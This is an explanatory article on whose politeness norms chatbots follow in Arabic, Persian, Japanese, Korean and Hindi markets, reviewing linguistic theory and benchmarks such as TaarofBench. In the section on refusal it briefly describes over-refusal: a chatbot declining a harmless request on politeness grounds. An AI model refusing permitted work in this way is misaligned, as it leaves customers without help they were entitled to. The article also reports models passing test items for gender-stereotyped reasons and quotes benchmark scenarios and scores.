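# Whose politeness norms customer-facing chatbots follow in Arabic and other non-Western markets

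## What politeness is and where a chatbot's manners come from

Customer-facing chatbots are programs that answer a business's customers or a public service's users in ordinary written language. Most now run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. A few companies train these models, mainly on English, and thousands of other businesses build on them. A model that answers in Arabic, Persian, Hindi or Japanese still has to greet, apologize, disagree and decline, and how it does so reflects somebody's idea of courtesy. Linguists have argued since the 1970s over how much such ideas differ between societies.

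In an invented example, a customer named Khalid complains to an online shop that his order was due on Sunday, it is now Wednesday and nobody has called him. An American agent might answer, "Hi Khalid, I'm so sorry about the delay. Your package will be there tomorrow, and I've refunded your shipping." An agent in Riyadh or Kuwait might open with *hayyak Allah*, a welcome that literally asks God to grant the customer life, and call Khalid "my brother". The agent might apologize with *haggak alayna* ("your right is upon us") and promise delivery with *abshir*, roughly "rejoice, it is as good as done", then close with thanks and a blessing. The two replies convey much the same information, but the American one would probably seem bare if translated word for word into Arabic, and the Gulf one would seem overdone in English.

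Real replies support part of this contrast. In *Online Corporate Apology Strategies Posted on Twitter in Arabic*, Aldossary and Mahzari divided 271 of one company's Arabic replies to complaints into "moves", stretches of text that each serve one purpose. They counted 1,045 moves of twelve kinds. Closings were the most frequent, followed by openings and offers of repair. Promises, reassurance, appreciation, expressions of feeling and compensation appeared in the Arabic replies but not in the English, Japanese and Chinese studies used for comparison. In the English study of replies to hotel reviews, thanks were the most frequent (111 of 526 moves), followed by apologies (105), while openings numbered 63. Some of these differences may be unrelated to language, because a hotel answering a review is in a different position from a company answering a tweet.

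Gulf replies can also be less yielding than British ones. *A pragmatic study of the X complaints and responses to complaints* (2025) compares 400 posts from the accounts of British Airways and Saudi Airlines. British Airways staff were readier to offer a remedy and admit responsibility, while Saudi Airlines staff tended to accept a complaint only in part.

*Perception of Personality and Naturalness through Dialogues by Native Speakers* (Makatchev and Simmons, 2011) reports an experiment done while developing robot receptionists for Qatar and the United States. 166 Americans and 155 native speakers of Arabic judged the same short English dialogues. The Americans found formal wording unnatural in greetings, answers to questions and disagreements, but the Arabic speakers did not. Only 20 of the 155 Arabic speakers were in Gulf countries, and each condition tested only one wording, so the result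 is better evidence that such differences exist than of what Gulf customers want.

### Face, warmth and imposition

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published their theory of politeness in 1978 and revised it in 1987. The theory centres on face, the public standing that a person claims in an interaction. *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness* (Haugh, 2005) reports their definitions of its two aspects. Positive face is the desire that at least some others find one's wants desirable, which is roughly a desire for approval. Negative face is the desire that others not impede one's actions. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here.

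Almost anything a person says can threaten someone's claim to approval or to freedom. Khalid's complaint threatens the shop's claim to approval. If the shop asks him to stay at home between nine and five for a second delivery, it threatens his freedom. Speakers who expect such a threat can soften it with positive politeness, which shows warmth through compliments, interest or a friendly form of address. They can also use negative politeness, which plays down the imposition, as in "I was wondering whether you might possibly be in tomorrow." Or they can hint at the request without stating it, or drop it altogether. When the matter is urgent or trivial, people often speak directly.

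Brown and Levinson expressed the choice as a sum. The weight of a threat is

W = P + D + R

where P is the hearer's power over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how serious an imposition the act counts as in that culture. The larger W is, the more softening a speaker needs. Khalid is a stranger to the shop and can take his custom elsewhere, so D is high and P is not negligible. Asking him to confirm his address adds little. Telling him that he will get no refund adds a good deal.

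Culture affects the sum most plainly through R. Two societies could use the same formula and still disagree about whether a phone call from the courier is considerate or intrusive. Brown and Levinson said relatively little about R, and Pizziconi, who defends much of their theory in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, counts this neglect among its real weaknesses.

### Politeness as knowing one's place

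Brown and Levinson claimed that face, in this double sense, underlies politeness in every language. The best-known objection came from two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide. Matsumoto's example was the sentence "Today is Saturday". In Japanese it ends in *da* in plain speech, *desu* in polite speech and *degozaimasu* when the speaker shows marked respect. Saying what day it is imposes on nobody, but the speaker still has to choose a level of respect based on who is listening.

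Ide calls the principle behind such choices *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment", which means behaving according to one's sense of place or role in a situation. In an interview with Mishina (1994), *A New Perspective on Women's Language in Japanese*, she called American usage "volitional" because American speakers actively choose a form, whereas in Japanese, she said, the situation determines the appropriate form and "the speaker has little choice". She also described the anthropologist Miyako Inoue's fieldwork in Japanese companies with women executives, who spoke more politely than the office workers below them. If polite forms only expressed deference to the powerful, one would expect the reverse. Ide's explanation is that honorifics, the words and grammatical forms that mark respect, also display the speaker's dignity. On that view, a shop whose chatbot uses honorifics with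 Khalid is displaying its own dignity as well as deferring to him.

Pizziconi accepts that Japanese speakers mark respect even when nothing threatens anyone's face, but denies that this makes Japanese a separate case. Japanese speakers also soften criticism and requests, using much the same devices as English speakers. Pizziconi argues that cultures differ in what counts as losing or gaining face, and in how openly people must attend to it. Another linguist, Mayumi Usami, tried to show that the formula can explain the three versions of "Today is Saturday" after all. In Usami's account, a more powerful listener raises P, which raises W, so the speaker chooses a more polite form.

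Haugh finds this unconvincing, since the formula measures threats and Usami has not explained why a remark about Saturday should count as a threat. But he does not accept a fixed code of place either, because people's use of honorifics varies too much for social rules to be dictating it. He proposes that Japanese politeness depends on the group a person belongs to and the position that person stands in. A secretary who takes a call from outside the firm will use humble forms when speaking about the boss, because both are then on the company's side, as a company's chatbot is in every conversation.

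These terms can lead to caricature. *Rethinking discernment* (2013) objects that they have divided the world into East Asian "discernment cultures" and "volitional" Western ones, and tries to keep the idea of discernment by tying it to convention and ritual, which every society has. Ide's later work is more conciliatory than this dispute suggests. *Sachiko Ide*, John Benjamins' page on her writings, lists a 2025 chapter in which she offers an approach based on *ba*, a Japanese notion of place, as a complement to Western theories.

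Ritual is a useful idea for understanding politeness in Arabic. For *Politeness in Libyan Arabic*, Asswae (2018) recorded friends, families, tribal gatherings and three workplaces in Libya, and found that hospitality was one of the dominant politeness norms and that religion lay behind most of the others. Norms in the Gulf may differ, but the finding suggests another reading of the blessing in the invented reply to Khalid. It may be closer to a greeting that people notice mainly when it is missing, though Brown and Levinson would class it as a display of warmth chosen for its effect.

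If politeness is entirely strategic, a chatbot developer can set warmth and caution separately for each market. If Ide is even partly right, the model also needs information about the customer, such as age, rank or relationship, and a chat usually provides very little of it. Pizziconi and Haugh both concede that some marking of respect happens without any threat to face, so the model needs this information under either theory.

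### Standard Arabic and the dialects

The first choice for an Arabic chatbot is which Arabic to write. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written language that the Arab countries share. People learn it at school, read it in newspapers and hear it in news broadcasts, but nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. At home and in shops they speak a dialect: Gulf, Iraqi, Egyptian, Levantine or Maghrebi, each of which varies a good deal. Linguists call this use of separate formal and everyday varieties diglossia.

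Even the most common words differ between varieties of Arabic. "I want" is *urid* in MSA, *abi* or *abgha* in much of the Gulf, *arid* in Iraq, *ayiz* in Egypt (when a man is speaking), *biddi* in the Levant and *bghit* in Morocco. Dialects have no official spelling, but people type them constantly in private messages. A customer may well type a complaint in dialect too, and two words of it can be enough to tell roughly where the customer comes from.

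MSA and dialect are therefore also registers, varieties suited to different situations. A reply in MSA sounds official and isn't tied to any region, while a reply in dialect sounds like a person from a particular place. The dialect phrase *haggak alayna* would look odd in a letter from a ministry. Arabic verbs and pronouns also mark the gender of the person addressed, so a chatbot that doesn't know the customer's gender must guess it or choose wording that avoids marking it. Writing in English gives a chatbot no practice in handling this or in choosing between MSA and dialect.

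### Wording, judging and refusing

How a chatbot words its own replies is the most visible way it can apply a politeness norm, and the easiest for a customer to complain about.

A model can also apply politeness norms to what other people write. A business may use one to sort incoming messages, pass angry customers to a human or end conversations that the model scores as abusive. In *Speech Acts of Complaint on Arabic Twitter*, Alghamdi (2023) studied Saudi complaints to the online retailer Noon, using 12,200 tweets for a keyword analysis and another 1,000 for closer coding. Most were direct and confrontational, writers sharpened their wording more often than they softened it, and the most common demand was that the company put things right. Alghamdi judged the complaints generally impolite but concluded that a simple division into polite and impolite could not account for them. A system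 that treats bluntness as abuse would reject many ordinary messages. A model that writes courteously may still misclassify an insult, so its ability to judge politeness needs separate tests. *ADAB* (2026), for instance, provides 10,000 Arabic examples in three politeness categories and reports how 40 model configurations classify them.

Refusal is the bluntest of the three. Khalid might ask for help writing an angry public review of the courier, and the chatbot might decline on the grounds that the text would be insulting. If the review is harmless, this is over-refusal, which means rejecting an acceptable request as if it were harmful. The customer sees the refusal but seldom learns which norm produced it. With a hidden abuse score, the customer may not even learn that anyone applied a norm.

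### Five places where a norm can enter

A chatbot's manners come first from the text its model is trained on. The provider, the company or institute that trains the model, decides which text to collect, what to filter out and how much of each language to include. The model learns manners from this text even though nobody wrote it for that purpose, because predicting apologies well requires learning how the people in the data apologize. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), summarizes earlier research as showing that systems trained mostly on English tend to fall back on Anglophone norms that favour directness.

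Preference training comes next. Raters, people paid to label answers, look at two replies to the same message and mark the better one. From many such judgments the provider fits a scoring model, commonly on the assumption that

probability that raters prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score of a reply and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The provider then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. The formula has no term for where the raters grew up. If they resemble the Americans in Makatchev and Simmons's experiment, a formal greeting loses points for seeming unnatural, and the loss may carry over into languages that the raters never read. Providers choose the raters and write their instructions, although the work itself often goes to contractors. Many also use an LLM judge, a language model in place of the human rater,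 which brings in the preferences of that model too.

Providers also write down how they want their models to behave, sometimes in long public documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The provider alone decides what these documents contain. The rules guide the raters and the LLM judges, and some providers also train on them directly. They usually cover tone. For example, a rule against flattery looks neutral in English but could remove the compliments that open a polite request in other languages.

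The operator, the business or public body that deploys the model to its own customers, controls the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's message. Khalid's shop could use it to require Gulf dialect, a greeting and a religious closing, or to forbid any admission of fault. An operator can change the prompt in an afternoon, but only within the limits set by the provider. The model can also follow the prompt only as far as its abilities allow, so an instruction to write Kuwaiti Arabic will not work well if the model has not learned the dialect.

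Finally, a separate model called a moderation filter scores the customer's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The provider may run one filter for all its operators, and an operator may add its own or, where the provider allows it, change the threshold. People labelled the examples used to train the filter, so it again matters whose sense of offence those labels reflect.

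A bare reply to Khalid could come from any of the first four. The training text may have held little Gulf customer service, the raters may have disliked ceremony, the rules may have required concision, or a head office in another country may have written the system prompt. An outsider can't tell which from the reply alone, but can test the system prompt by changing it and sending the same message again. Separating the effects of preference training from those of the training text requires the model as it was before tuning, which only some providers release. Providers seldom publish the training text in full.

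### The default style in English

These models' behaviour in English is a useful baseline for studying their behaviour in other languages. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared how people and models handle the delicate task of telling someone what they thought of their performance. In each scenario, a character has given a talk, played a concert or made a film, and asks another character how it was. The scenario specifies the second character's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether they want to be informative, kind or both. A fourth version leaves out the aim. Thirteen settings, four ratings and four versions of the aim make 208 scenarios, all in English.

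In the first experiment, eleven models chose from eight answers, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The researchers compared their choices with those of people in an earlier study. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, GPT-4o scored 0.75 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.41, while the smallest models scored close to zero. The better models had picked up the human habit of saying that a bad performance "wasn't terrible". They sometimes softened their wording even when the stated aim was accuracy, whereas people with that aim tended to say the performance was bad. In one variant, the researchers gave the speaker a race, an occupation and one of five American home cities, but this made no real difference.

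In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies, 1,248 in all. Another 156 people compared them in pairs and preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of trials. The margin was widest when the aim was to be informative.

Zhao and Hawkins then labelled the politeness strategies in every reply using Brown and Levinson's categories, with two language models as annotators and manual checks of their work. People and models both grew warmer as the rating rose. But when people had something good to say, they also dropped their hedges and indirect phrasing, while the models kept more of theirs. The difference in overall strategy use was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. People also wrote "awesome" and "great" where the models tended to write "fabulous" and "excellent". The researchers worry that a listener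 may think hedged praise is lukewarm.

The analysis does not explain why the judges preferred the models. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of strategies, and Zhao and Hawkins suspect that judges picked whichever reply sounded nicer. A provider that used judgments like these for preference training would get no clear signal against the excess hedging.

The source of the hedging is also uncertain. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that tuning for harmlessness may have led the models to prioritize not imposing over being warm, but their multiple-choice results lend this little support. They tested two large models before and after tuning, and the match with human answers rose only from 0.66 to 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.65 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5 72B. However, choosing among eight fixed sentences is a poor test of hedging, and the free-writing test included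 only tuned models. The models also date from 2024, and giving feedback on a concert differs from answering a customer about a late parcel.

The result is compatible with the textbook's description of the Anglophone default as direct, because the two rest on different comparisons. The models hedge too much compared with English speakers delivering good news, but they come to the point too fast compared with speakers who practise taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness in which people don't mean offers and refusals literally. Hedging protects the listener's freedom but does not supply the missing ritual. It also doesn't please everyone equally. When Makatchev and Simmons's receptionist hedged an apology with words like "perhaps" and "I think", the Americans took it as a sign of an agreeable person, but the Arabic speakers did not.

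## Persian ritual politeness and the TaarofBench test

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may decline the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." The offer is taarof, or ritual politeness, and the driver still expects to be paid. An Iranian passenger would insist on paying, and the driver might decline once more before accepting the money. A foreign passenger who answers "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and gets out has made a mistake. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) opens with this scene and presents TaarofBench, the first test of how well language models handle such exchanges.

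Hospitality works in much the same way. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who turns down food twice and accepts only the third offer, which is the sincere one. Someone complimented on a scarf may offer it to the admirer, who should not take it. A lender may urge a borrower who returns a book to keep it longer. But taarof is sometimes out of place. If a cookery teacher is unsure of a new recipe and asks a student to taste the cake, a polite refusal looks unhelpful.

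A chatbot could make mistakes by taking taarof literally or by imitating it. A Persian-speaking customer who answers the offer of a replacement with "please don't trouble yourself" may be waiting for the shop to offer again, but a chatbot might close the case. Iranian shopkeepers also sometimes insist that a customer need not pay, and a chatbot that copied them might commit its operator to an unintended refund.

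### How the test works

Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and turned them into role-plays. They write each scenario as a set of six elements:

I = {E, R_u, R_m, C, U, A_exp}

Each TaarofBench scenario specifies the place (E), the user's role (R_u), the model's role (R_m), a line of background (C), what the user says (U), and the kind of reply that Persian etiquette expects (A_exp). The model receives everything except A_exp and has to supply the next line of the conversation. In one scenario, it plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The expected reply is to decline at first. In another, it plays a chief executive, and an employee who has brought in a traditional tea offers some after a meeting. Here declining could seem disrespectful. Both scenarios involve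 the offer of a drink at work, so a model can't pass both by giving the same stock reply.

About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof and 30% for a straightforward reply. They cover twelve topics, such as gifts, payment, compliments and requests, and slightly more than half are casual. GPT-4 wrote two variants of each original scenario, changing the place or the roles but keeping the same rule, and five native speakers reviewed all 450 scenarios. The paper gives the number of originals as 100 in one passage and 150 in another, but only 150 fits the total. Each test covers a single reply, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model that refuses the first offer would accept the third.

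The model always plays a person, such as a neighbour, a student or a friend, so the scores measure how well it imitates an Iranian. They don't measure whether Iranian customers want taarof from a machine.

The expected replies come from uneven written descriptions of taarof. Of the 30 types, 12 rest wholly or partly on two sources, a 2024 journal article and the *Cultural Atlas*, an Australian online guide. Some of the rest come from research on Iranians living in Canada or Australia. Guides like these tend to simplify customs. In one scenario the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss proposes a sushi dinner, and the approved reply doesn't mention the allergy, at least initially. A reply that promised to find a sushi restaurant without seafood failed. It may have broken the documented rule, but an operator probably wouldn't want a chatbot to learn that rule.

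GPT-4 also acted as judge. It read the scenario, the reply and the expectation, and answered yes or no on whether the reply met the expectation. The researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 47 (94%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Giving the judge the expectation is a sensible precaution because it then needs no knowledge of Iran, but it can pass replies that meet the expectation and make little sense. In one published example, GPT-4 accepted a reply in which a retrained model insists on buying a friend's popcorn at the cinema because the friend is "a guest in our home".

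### How the models and people scored

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small model Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, which is Llama 3 8B with further training on Persian text. The five scored between 34% and 42% where etiquette called for taarof, and between 76% and 93% where it called for a straightforward reply. In the taarof cases, Llama 3 did best with 41.7% and Dorna came next with 40.7%, so the extra Persian text brought no advantage.

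DeepSeek V3 had the best overall score, 56.2%. A program that performed the ritual correctly every time, even when the occasion didn't call for it, would have scored about 70%.

All five models did best on gifts. Sadr and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also favour an initial refusal, so the pattern is common in the training text. Requests and compliments were hardest. Models with similar overall scores had different weaknesses. DeepSeek V3 met the expectation in 64.3% of payment scenarios but did badly on requests, while Claude did comparatively well on scenarios about who sits or goes first.

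For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were heritage speakers (who typically learn a language at home in another country), and eleven were not Iranian. On the scenarios that called for taarof, the native speakers scored 81.8%, the heritage speakers 60.0% and the non-Iranians 42.3%, about the same as the best model. When a host who had offered chocolate several times said, "I won't take no for an answer," one non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" On the other scenarios, the groups' scores were much closer, at 90.9%, 87.3% and 81.8%.

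Each group had only eleven people, but the gap of nearly 40 points between native speakers and outsiders is too wide to be explained by sample size. The native speakers' score of 81.8% is less reliable as an upper limit for the models. Eleven Iranians of another generation or from another city might have scored noticeably higher or lower, and the models answered all 450 scenarios while the people answered 30. The native speakers also missed almost a fifth of the expected replies. Some of those misses may be slips, but others may come from scenarios where the books describe stricter rules than people follow.

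Ordinary measures of politeness did not detect the problem. Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text into four classes from polite to impolite, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation. Many of the failures were friendly. When offered some of a colleague's lunch, the model wrote, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." When complimented on its handwriting, it said thank you and described how much it had been practising.

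Sadr and colleagues take this gap as a sign of the limits of Western politeness frameworks, but it reflects the limits of scoring tone at least as much. A missing refusal does not show in the wording, so a classifier for courteous language would overlook it whichever country's manners it was based on. Either way, an operator whose dashboard reports 85% polite replies learns very little about whether Persian-speaking customers find the replies appropriate.

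### Is it Western directness?

Sadr and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of scenario to "a systemic bias toward Western-style directness", and van Duijn and colleagues repeat that explanation in their textbook. The most common failures fit this explanation, since the models accepted offers at once, asked for things outright and agreed with compliments.

However, the high scores on the other scenarios add little support, since a model that had never been trained on taarof would also do well on them. The study also could not isolate Western norms, because its comparison group was non-Iranian rather than specifically Western, and none of its scenarios tests a third culture's rules. DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese company, showed the same pattern in English, but this proves little because Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text. *Progressing beyond Art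 Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) offers a more modest explanation, that the models were trained mostly on text in other languages, written with other expectations. That would explain the low scores even if the models had no particular bias toward directness.

Most of the failed replies may be better described as literal than direct. The model takes offers at face value and responds to compliments with gratitude. Preference training could encourage this, because raters who judge helpfulness will often reward a reply that takes the user at their word. TaarofBench can't show whether it does, because all five models had already been tuned.

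### The effect of asking in Persian

When the researchers translated all the scenarios into Persian and ran the test again, the models did better on those that called for taarof. This is the strongest evidence that the models had learned something about taarof. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 3 12.8, and Dorna 11.0.

Translating the prompts into Persian added no information about the rules of taarof, so DeepSeek V3 must have learned a good part of them in training. It failed to apply them in English, even though every English prompt placed the scene in Iran. The large models, then, had learned much of the norm but did not use it. Even in Persian, DeepSeek V3 missed the expectation nearly a third of the time. The two small models met it only a little more than half the time in Persian, so they had probably learned less of the norm.

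In another version, the researchers kept the scenarios in English but deleted the words "in Iran". The three large models scored about the same as before, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. Sadr and colleagues conclude that the more powerful models often overlook the country. Since the large models met the Persian expectation in roughly a third of cases even when nothing in the prompt mentioned Iran, many of their successes seem to come from situations where English and Persian manners agree, such as saying "you shouldn't have" when given a present.

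The Persian gain may be overstated. Stock taarof phrases are easier to recognize in Persian than in an English paraphrase, so translation may have restored a clue as well as changing the language. The gains also concern only scenarios that called for taarof, so part of them could come from a greater readiness to refuse things in general. And Sadr and colleagues do not say whether the 50 replies they checked by hand included any in Persian, so GPT-4 may be a less reliable judge of Persian replies than the 94% suggests. Still, these problems alone are unlikely to account for a gain of over 30 points.

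Telling the model in the system prompt that the customers are Iranian may help much less than having it read and write Persian throughout. A service that translates each message into English, generates an answer and translates it back could lose most of that benefit.

Changing the language can also affect other norms, and not always for the better. ADL's *Lost in Translation* describes a chatbot's replies when asked whether recent American behaviour toward Iran has been "Jewlike". In English the chatbot identifies the word as an antisemitic slur, but in Persian it discusses geopolitical strategy and rarely mentions antisemitism. ADL is an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, so it has a strong interest in the subject, and this is only one question. Still, the effect resembles the one in TaarofBench, in that the model applies a norm in one language and neglects it in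 the other.

### Gender and right answers for the wrong reasons

Some of the models' correct replies depended on the user's gender. The researchers made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of a character, with the same expected reply for both. GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude scored 46.4% and 32.7%. The other three models also scored higher when the user was a woman, but their differences were not statistically significant.

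Some of the research behind the benchmark suggests that Iranians may use more taarof with women, but the models gave reasons based on gender stereotypes instead. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as etiquette requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". In a restaurant, it insisted on paying because it was customary for the man to do so, although none of the models had been told that they were men. Claude turned down a woman's offer to stay behind with the camping gear because, it said, a woman alone would not be safe.

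A yes-or-no judge counts all of these replies as correct. But a model that declines lunch because it associates Iran with segregation of the sexes has not applied taarof and might well offend the customer. Several non-Iranian participants made similar mistakes when they insisted on carrying the heavy bag or paying the bill because, they said, men should. Such replies do not show how much a model knows about taarof, and they suggest that the English scores are, if anything, too high.

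### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues also tried to improve Llama 3 8B. The simplest method was to put twelve worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic. This raised the model's score on held-out scenarios that called for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%. They attribute the gain to knowledge the model already had. That may be partly right, but the examples also show what to do in each topic, so a model with no prior knowledge could have improved somewhat by imitating them. The Persian prompts are better evidence of prior knowledge because they contained no answers.

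The other two methods changed the model itself. The researchers set aside 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing, keeping the three versions of each situation together, and assembled 532 labelled examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises producing the approved reply. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies, one approved and one rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce the quantity

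−log σ(β[log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model being trained assigns to a reply, p₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original, and σ is the same function as in ordinary preference training. The quantity shrinks as training makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. DPO does not need a separate scoring model.

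The test results below come from Sadr and colleagues. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, which show how small the test was.

| Llama 3 8B | Taarof called for (78) | Straightforward reply called for (27) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) | 46 (43.8%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) | 67 (63.8%) |
| After DPO | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) | 81 (77.1%) |

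The gains on taarof were 21.8 and 42.3 percentage points, and DPO brought the small model close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The model's score on the other scenarios also rose slightly, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

Supervised fine-tuning scored 93.5% on the scenarios it had trained on but only 59.0% on new ones, so the model had largely memorized them. It made ten passes through the data and DPO made three, so the comparison between them is not entirely fair. DPO scored higher on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on (68.4%). It may have benefited from a lucky split, since the 78 test scenarios that called for taarof come from only 26 situations. The split also separated situations but not the rules behind them, so a model could meet "decline an invitation at first" in training and again in the test, in a different setting.

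Another weakness is that GPT-4 graded the results after writing the variants and many of the good and bad training replies, which people then filtered. Llama 3 may therefore have learned, in part, what GPT-4 accepts as taarof. A better test would have a panel of Iranians judge the replies without seeing the rule, which would not cost much with 105 scenarios.

The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can change this behaviour in a small model, whether by teaching it the rules or by making it use what it already knew. Later work gives reasons to check for side effects. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on cultural data brought several models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of the target groups, but made the answers far more uniform. A chatbot with this problem would perform taarof with everyone, including the many Iranians who find it tiresome. *The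 Culture Funnel* (2026) warns that small cultural datasets can cause overfitting and make a model forget other skills. It also reports that only 15% of the 3.1 million examples in a general fine-tuning dataset had any cultural content, which helps explain why general tuning leaves such gaps.

### What newer models can do

All of these models date from 2024 and are several generations old, but van Duijn and colleagues still used their scores to illustrate the problem in October 2026. Tests of newer models on related tasks give some idea of what has changed.

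The closest thing to a retest comes from *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models in Persian with 535 short questions about Iranian social norms, such as what one does in a bazaar. With GPT-5 as judge, GPT-5 scored 41.7%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.1%, and DeepSeek V3, the older model from TaarofBench, scored 44.3%. A year of general progress had evidently done little to improve how models handle social norms. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did much better on everyday facts about Iranian life, scoring 71.9% and 81.6%.

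The resemblance to the TaarofBench scores is a coincidence, though. Each question has a single accepted answer of about three words, so a sensible reply in other words can be marked wrong. When people checked GPT-5's marking on the factual questions, they found it too strict more often than too lenient. A second scoring method, based on similarity of meaning, gives nearly every model exactly five points more than GPT-5 did on the social norms. Two independent measurements would be unlikely to differ so uniformly, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

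Sakhaeirad and colleagues compared models' knowledge of Persian customs with their ability to apply them. Their 315 questions cover 81 customs and superstitions, including taarof. Seven small models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% on questions that set a custom in a scene. This gap fits the idea that models don't always use what they know, but some wrong answers may come from missing knowledge. One scene, for example, requires knowing that traditional medicine classes melon as a "cold" food.

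In their paired questions, one person follows a custom and another breaks it, and the model must judge whether each acted according to Persian tradition. Qwen2-7B approved 84% of the correct behaviour but caught only 19% of the violations. Llama 3.1 8B caught 73% of the violations, while Dorna2, the same model after further training on Persian text, caught 30% but approved more of the correct behaviour. The researchers suspect that Persian text mostly mentions customs with approval, so the model learns to say yes whenever one comes up. This may also be why the first Dorna gained nothing on TaarofBench, since more Persian text makes a model familiar with the words but seldom shows someone getting taarof wrong.

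Current frontier models are better at interpreting courteous language that isn't meant literally, but they are still unreliable. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests mock politeness, where pleasant words carry a hostile meaning, and GPT-6 Astra leads its ranking of 33 models with 73.5%. Taarof is benevolent, and a model that recognizes mock politeness may not handle taarof well, but both require recognizing when kind words aren't meant literally.

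The clearest recent evidence that models fail to use what they know about a user's culture concerns units of measurement and price rather than politeness. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote nearly 5,000 conversations, a third of them in the style of customer support, with hints that the user came from one of ten countries, including Iran. A hint might be the name of a local shop or the format of a phone number. The model then had to give a temperature, a distance or a price in the units that person would use. After one hint the best models could name the country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right, but they chose the right units much less often. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, the gap closed for the larger models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe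 a similar gap in a coordination game, where GPT-4 could predict that its partner would take turns but did not take turns itself until it had to state the prediction before each move.

The same remedy may not work for taarof, because units are fixed by country, while taarof depends on rank, closeness and how often someone has already offered. TaarofBench is public, so an operator could easily test the remedy. They could add one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to consider what the customer's words mean in the customer's culture before replying, then rerun the 450 scenarios in English.

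## Levels of respect in Japanese, Korean, Javanese and Hindi

In Japanese, Korean, Javanese and Hindi, almost every sentence shows a level of respect, because verbs, pronouns or everyday words change with the speaker's relationship to the listener. By contrast, a chatbot for Persian speakers may handle many messages before one includes an offer that nobody means literally. English speakers use the same verb "wait" with a child and a judge, and although they can add "sir" or "would you mind", they can also leave these out and sound neutral.

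*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes the Japanese system, keigo, as mandatory. Keigo has respectful forms for what the other person does, humble forms for what the speaker does, and polite forms for general courtesy. Korean traditionally has six speech levels, marked mainly at the end of the sentence, and three of them cover most modern conversation. Hindi has three words for "you" (*tu*, *tum* and *aap*), and the verb changes with them. A shop that wants to say "Please wait a moment" in any of these languages therefore has to choose a level of respect.

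| Language and level | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, plain | *chotto matte* | The customer is a friend or a junior |
| Japanese, polite | *chotto matte kudasai* | Two strangers on an equal footing |
| Japanese, respectful | *shōshō omachi kudasai* | Staff are serving a customer |
| Korean, *hae* | *jamkkan gidaryeo* | The two are close, or the customer is much younger |
| Korean, *haeyo* | *jamkkanman gidaryeo juseyo* | The speaker is friendly but respectful |
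| Korean, *hapsyo* | *jamsiman gidaryeo jusipsio* | The speaker is acting in an official role |
| Hindi, *tu* | *zara ruk* | Intimacy or contempt |
| Hindi, *tum* | *zara ruko* | Familiarity, or talking to a junior |
| Hindi, *aap* | *zara rukiye* | Respect, as to a customer or an elder |

A bank that wrote *zara ruk* (Hindi for "wait a moment") would insult most of its customers, although a mother can say it to her son with affection. Leaving out the pronoun doesn't avoid the problem, because the verb ending still shows the level of respect.

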